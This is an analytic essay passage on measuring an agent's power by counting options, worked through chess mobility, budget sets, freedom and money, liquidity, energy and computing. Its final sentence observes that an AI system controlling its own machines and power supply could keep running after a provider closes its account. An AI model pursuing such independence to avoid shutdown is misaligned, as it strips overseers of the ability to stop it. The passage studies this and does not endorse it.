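POWER averages how well an agent could do across the goals it might have, but a chess player has only one goal. Averaging over arbitrary goals, such as getting a bishop into a corner, would count abilities that don't help the player win. Mobility still correlates with winning, and the usual reason for valuing options, that an agent might want different things, can't explain why.

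Chess players don't know which moves will work. If each legal move independently has a 10% chance of being good enough, the chance that at least one is good enough is 41% with 5 moves, 79% with 15, 96% with 30 and 98.5% with 40. Extra moves therefore help a player who has few much more than one who already has many.

However many legal moves a player has, they still have to find the good one. Barthelemy measured the gap between Stockfish's evaluations of the best and second-best moves, which is typically around 0.1. At one point in the 2023 world championship, however, Ding Liren's best move scored 0.19 and his next best scored −0.58. He played a move that scored −0.65.

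An experiment with random numbers shows how not knowing which moves work can lead a player to favour mobility. Beal and Smith (1994) had a program look several moves ahead and give each position it reached a random score. The program assumed that it would choose the highest scores available and its opponent the lowest. When it looked only one move ahead, it was in effect playing at random, but its play improved rapidly as it looked further.

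Suppose White has two moves, one that leaves Black a single reply and another that leaves Black three. The first is worth one random number to White, and the second is worth the lowest of three. The first is better unless its number is the lowest of all four, so White chooses it 75% of the time. Having more choices later helps White, because the best of many random numbers tends to be higher than the best of a few. The same arithmetic made POWER rise with the number of options, but here the random numbers represent ignorance of how to win, not different goals.

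Levene and Fenner proved a general version under simplifying assumptions in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. Suppose one move always leaves the player at least as many choices as another move does, and leaves the opponent no more. The program is then at least as likely to pick the first move. The proof doesn't show that such moves are good, because that depends on the game.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* reports a test by Beal and Smith in which two programs judged positions by material, and one of them added a random number worth less than a pawn. When both programs looked five moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, the one with the random number scored 63% against the other. When both also followed captures to the end, it scored 97%. This partly answers Turing, because the random number makes the program lean towards mobility,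 and the program plays better for it even though it can't recognize any other advantage besides material.

A perfect player would not need to count the available moves, because one winning move is as good as thirty. Shannon imagined two such players looking at the pieces and immediately agreeing on the result. Computers can essentially do this for positions with six pieces or fewer by looking up the result in a table.

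## Worked example: money and other resources

Money is the obvious case for a measure based on options because people with very different plans all find it useful. Waggish (2017), in *Georg Simmel's Philosophy of Money*, quotes Simmel's remark that a rich man has influence "not only by what he does but also by what he could do". Simmel added that German uses one word, *Vermögen*, for both a fortune and the ability to do something. Unlike a chess player's moves, the options money gives depend on what is for sale.

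### Counting what a budget can buy

Suppose a shop sells bread, soap and pens at 1 unit of money each, and a shopper has 10 units. Each of her options is a bundle, which specifies how many of each good she buys. She may keep some of the money.

To count the bundles, lay her 10 coins in a row and place three dividers among them. The coins before the first divider buy bread, the next group buys soap, the next buys pens, and she keeps the rest. Each bundle matches exactly one arrangement. There are 13 places in the row, and choosing 3 of them for the dividers can be done in 286 ways. With *m* units of money and *n* goods, the number of bundles is

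(m + n)! / (m! n!).

| Goods on sale | Bundles for 10 units | Bundles for 20 units | Doubling multiplies the count by | Bits added by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 21 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 66 | 231 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 286 | 1,771 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1,001 | 10,626 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 30,045,015 | 163 | 7.3 |

Doubling an agent's money doesn't multiply its options by a fixed amount. Depending on the shop, the agent can get twice as many options, six times as many or 163 times as many. Even a small change in stock can change the multiplier. If the shop starts selling pens in both blue and black, three goods become four and the multiplier rises from 6.2 to 10.6, so the result again depends on the level of description.

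Counting bundles is a worse measure when the shoppers use different shops. A shopper with 5 units and ten goods to choose from can buy 3,003 bundles, while one with 20 units and three goods can buy only 1,771. The first shopper may be better placed, but the count would be the same if the ten goods were pens in ten different colours.

### What logarithms repair

Taking logarithms, as empowerment does, makes the numbers easier to handle. With three goods, 10 units of money give 8.16 bits and 20 units give 10.79. With ten goods, they give 17.50 and 24.84 bits. Doubling the money therefore raises the logarithm by 32% with three goods and by 42% with ten, while the number of options itself grows by factors of about 6 and 163.

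Logarithms also make an extra unit count for less as a person gets richer. With three goods, another 1,000 units add about 3 bits for someone who already has 1,000, but only 0.4 for someone who has 10,000. That seems about right for most purposes.

But the number of goods still matters, because doubling a large budget adds about one bit per good. Dividing the score by the number of goods would cancel this effect, but it would absurdly give a shopper with 10 units a lower score in a shop with ten goods (1.75 bits) than in a shop with three (2.72 bits). Taking the logarithm alone doesn't change the ranking, so the shopper with 5 units choosing among ten colours of pen still ranks above the one with 20 units choosing among bread, soap and pens.

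### Comparing budgets without counting

People can buy flour or petrol in any quantity, so many budgets allow infinitely many bundles. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) gives this as its first reason for not counting bundles. Counting the points in the two prison cells failed for the same reason.

Economists call everything a person can afford at given prices her budget set. When two people face the same prices, we can compare their budget sets just by seeing which one contains the other. Someone with 20 units can buy everything that someone with 10 can, and more, no matter how many goods there are or how finely we divide them. This is close to Tarsney's suggestion that resources may widen an agent's options in every direction.

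Comparing people's options by containment can fail when prices differ. Suppose Petra's money buys at most 12 loaves or 6 train trips, or a mixture such as 6 loaves and 3 trips. Luis lives elsewhere, and his money buys at most 8 loaves or 9 trips. Only Petra can buy 12 loaves and only Luis can buy 9 trips, so neither person's options include all of the other's.

Assigning a number to each set would rank them, and many formulas could do this. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, studied bounded sets of goods bundles that include their own edges. They showed that different groups of plausible axioms lead to different kinds of formula, so choosing a formula means choosing axioms.

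Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, found three axioms that lead to volume. If a person has *m* units of money and the *n* goods cost p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, the volume of her budget set is

m<sup>n</sup> / (n! × p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>).

With two goods, this is the area of the triangle under the budget line. Petra's is 12 × 6 / 2 = 36 and Luis's is 8 × 9 / 2 = 36, so they tie.

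The axioms show why. Symmetry implies that a budget for at most 3 loaves or 2 trips ties with a budget for at most 2 loaves or 3 trips, because they are mirror images. Invariance of Scaling Effects means, roughly, that changing the units of any good does not change the ranking. Multiplying the loaves by 4 and the trips by 3 in both budgets turns the first into Petra's budget and the second into Luis's, so these tie as well. Monotonicity, which ranks larger sets higher, then orders the budgets whose areas differ.

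Volume works for infinite sets, but how much it grows when the money doubles depends on the number of goods. With n goods, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>n</sup>, which is 8 for three goods and 1,024 for ten. (The multipliers for bundles, 6.2 and 163, approach these figures as the units get smaller.) Volume also falls to zero when a good becomes unavailable. If Petra's railway closes, her triangle becomes a line with no area, however many loaves she can afford. Miyagishima (2012), in *Ranking linear budget sets with different available goods*, derived two rules for such cases from axioms, only some of which refer to people's preferences.

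Fayard and colleagues object to the symmetry axiom because it treats every dimension of a person's welfare as equally important. Someone short of food, for example, would not regard a loaf and a train trip as interchangeable. Vannucci and Savaglio (2009), in *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments*, extended the volume ranking to budget sets with curved or irregular edges and concluded that only "quite unusual conditions" would justify it as a ranking of freedom. They suggest this may be why welfare economists have ignored the ranking.

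Kolm (2005), in *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, disputes "one and a half" of Xu's three axioms and proposes a different measure. He draws a ray from the origin and measures how far along it the budget reaches. In effect, he chooses a fixed basket of goods and calculates how many such baskets the money would buy.

| Basket | Petra | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 loaves and 1 trip | 3.00 | 2.77 |
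| 1 loaf and 2 trips | 2.40 | 2.88 |

Twice the money now buys exactly twice as many baskets, whether there are three goods or ten. This works in Kolm's measure because the measurer decides in advance what the money is for by choosing a basket. Petra ranks above Luis if the measurer chooses the basket with more bread, but below him if the measurer chooses the one with more travel.

### Food and shelter first

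Bundle counts and volumes don't reflect which purchases matter most. People usually buy food and shelter first, then spend additional money mostly on variety.

Suppose the three goods are food, shelter and transport, again priced at 1 per unit, and that a decent life takes at least 4 units of food and 4 of shelter. Someone who can't walk far also needs 6 units of transport.

| Money | All bundles | Adequate for someone who can walk | Adequate for someone who can't |
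|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 165 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 286 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 680 | 84 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,771 | 455 | 84 |

The eighth unit adds 45 bundles, only one of which is adequate for anybody. Yet that unit probably benefits a person who can walk more than the next twelve units do together, though those add 454 adequate bundles. Weighting food and shelter by importance would reflect this, but a plain count can't.

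A measure of what someone could do to other people needs different weights. The first 8 units go to the food and shelter that keep a person alive and leave nothing to influence anyone with, so only the units beyond those matter for this measure. Cohen mentions in *Freedom and Money* (2001) that a rich person can credibly threaten to sue in situations where a poor person can't.

The last two columns of the table illustrate Amartya Sen's main point about income, which is that equal amounts of it can give people unequal options. With 20 units, both people can afford the same 1,771 bundles, but one has 455 adequate bundles to choose from and the other has 84. *Ranking Opportunity Profiles through Dependent Evaluation of Policies* (Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester, 2011) contrasts Sen's approach with that of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls emphasized certain resources, which he called primary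 goods, while Sen considered how resources interact with a person's abilities.

Fayard and colleagues point out that surroundings matter too. If the town introduced step-free buses, and the person who can't walk far then needed only 1 unit of transport instead of 6, his 20 units would give him 364 adequate bundles. His bank balance would stay the same, so anyone estimating power from bank balances would miss the change.

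### Is a lack of money a lack of freedom?

Many people accept that the poor can do less but deny that they are less free. Cohen sets out the argument for this view in three steps:

1. Interference by other people reduces freedom, but a lack of means does not.
2. Someone without money lacks means and doesn't suffer interference.
3. So a lack of money is not a lack of freedom.

Defenders of the free market can then add that a government's main task is to protect freedom, and conclude that relieving poverty is not part of that task.

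Critics on the left usually attack the first step, but Cohen grants it for the sake of argument and attacks the second. He imagines a healthy woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to board the train, but the staff will put her off if she has no ticket. If she tries to leave Selfridge's with a sweater she hasn't paid for, someone will stop her. Money removes this interference, so it differs from strength or intelligence, which a person can lack without anyone interfering with her.

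He compares money to a ticket in an imaginary society where the state owns everything. The ticket lists combinations of actions that the holder may perform, such as A and B and C, or B and C and D. If she tries anything else, armed officials stop her. A sum of money is in effect a very general ticket. The ticket's list is almost exactly a budget set, since each combination is a bundle and the whole list is everything the holder can afford. A ticket equivalent to 10 units in the shop with three goods would list 286 combinations.

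Isaiah Berlin, Cohen's teacher, took the other side. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Berlin says that a poor man is free to rent a room in an expensive hotel but lacks the means to use that freedom. If the economic system has kept the man from earning more, it has taken away his freedom to earn money, not his freedom to rent the room. Berlin admitted that this distinction might sound pedantic, but thought it was central to separating economic from political freedom. The distinction is hard to reconcile with his own description of freedom as depending on which doors other people have closed, because the hotel's staff would turn away a man who couldn't pay.

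Jonathan Wolff offers a better reply by separating permission from real possibility. Defenders of the market are right that the law permits the woman to go to Glasgow, but their critics are right that she has no real possibility of going. Wolff also gives reasons to care about a permission one can't use, such as the pleasure of living in a tolerant society. Cohen answers that each of these reasons depends on somebody being able to use the permission, now or later. But he accepts that permission matters in another way, since he would feel insulted if a state forbade him to visit Australia, even if he had no wish to go and could never afford the fare.

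The woman can't get to Glasgow on either account, so the trip doesn't count as one of her options when measuring her power. The dispute still matters for predicting how she might gain that option. A change in the law would help someone who lacked permission to travel, but she needs money for a ticket or a railway that lets her travel free.

### Cash, vouchers and things that are hard to sell

Suppose that 6 of a shopper's 10 units are vouchers for food, which is one of three goods on sale. She can buy 125 different bundles, compared with 286 if all 10 units were cash. Cash would allow all 125 and others, so containment ranks cash higher without any weights. If she would have spent at least 6 units of cash on food, her best bundle is the same with vouchers, and she loses nothing under the best-option rule.

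Fayard and colleagues describe two extreme ways to value a set of options. One is the best-option rule. The other scores a set by the value of the least valuable option that is out of reach, on the view that a person is free to reach a level of welfare only if every way of reaching it is open to her. Suppose goods are divisible and a bundle's value is the number of units in it. Ten units of cash score 10 on both measures. With the vouchers, the best bundle is still worth 10, but anything over 4 units of the other two goods is out of reach, so the second score drops to 4. Fayard and colleagues propose a compromise that depends on how much the person values choice.

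Ordinary money can also resemble a voucher. Simmel reports in *Philosophy of money* that in 1853 Turkey issued notes meant to be valid only in Constantinople, and that French paper money was once legal tender everywhere except the seaports. A merchant holding those French notes had the full range of options inland but might not have been able to pay for a cargo in a seaport.

An asset that is hard to sell restricts when its owner can spend, rather than which goods she can buy. Suppose she has no cash but owns a painting that would fetch 12 units from a dealer this week or 20 at an auction next spring. With three goods on sale, she can buy nothing today, any of 455 bundles this week, or any of 1,771 next spring. Someone with 20 units in cash can choose any of the 1,771 at any time. Economists call the cash more liquid because its owner can exchange it for other things quickly and at little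 cost. A statement of wealth that values both at 20 is accurate for next spring but greatly overstates what the painting's owner can buy today.

But the painting's owner can keep it, an option the other person may lack. If money can't buy another like it, neither person's option set contains the other's.

### Where nobody will trade

Turner points out that banknotes help people on Earth do many things but would be much less useful to somebody living alone near Alpha Centauri, who couldn't spend them. With no goods on sale, the formula for bundles gives 1 for any sum of money, because the only option is to buy nothing.

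The owner of money depends on other people even in a busy market. Simmel points out that nobody has to sell to her, as is obvious in a boycott. In the shop with three goods, suppose a separate trader sells each good and has a 50% chance of refusing to serve her. With her 10 units, she can then choose among about 65 bundles on average, down from 286. Cohen qualifies his comparison of money with tickets in the same way. Selfridge's may refuse to sell the sweater or may give it away, so money is not always sufficient or necessary to get it. He thinks such cases are too rare to matter much to the poor, but they matter more to someone under sanctions, or to an AI system that no bank will accept as a customer.

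Extra money also adds fewer options when everybody gets it. Cohen contrasts passports with plane tickets. A government can issue another passport without taking one from anyone, but giving one traveller a seat leaves one fewer for everyone else. If one shopper's money doubles from 10 units to 20, she can buy any of 1,771 bundles. If everyone's money doubles and the shops have no more to sell, prices may double too, leaving her with the original 286. The bundle count holds prices fixed, so it misses both this effect and the bargaining power of a buyer large enough to change prices.

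### Energy and computing power

Tarsney names energy and computing power alongside money. Both are all-purpose resources that help with many different goals. Doubling either one increases the number of options, and, as with money, the size of the increase depends on how many uses there are.

Using energy depends less on other people's consent than using money does. A person alone near Alpha Centauri could use solar panels to heat a shelter or run a workshop. But she would also need a heater and tools, because without them a charged battery would be about as useless to her as banknotes.

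Computing power needs more than that, including electricity, software and a problem that calculation can help with. Suppose a computer draws 1 kilowatt and its owner has a battery holding 10 kilowatt-hours. She can run the computer for 10 hours. A second computer would let her do the same amount of computing in 5 hours, but a second battery would let her do more in total. If we counted only computers, her computing power would appear to double when she bought the second one, even though she could do no more work with it. Sen's point about income also applies, because an owner with a better program can do more with the same machines.

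Energy and computing power are also harder to store than money. A battery slowly loses its charge, and an hour of idle computer time can't be used later. An owner can avoid some of this waste by selling what she doesn't need, but then she again depends on finding a buyer. Renting creates a similar dependence on the provider. An AI system that runs on rented computers loses them if the provider closes the account, whereas one that controls both the machines and their power supply could keep running.
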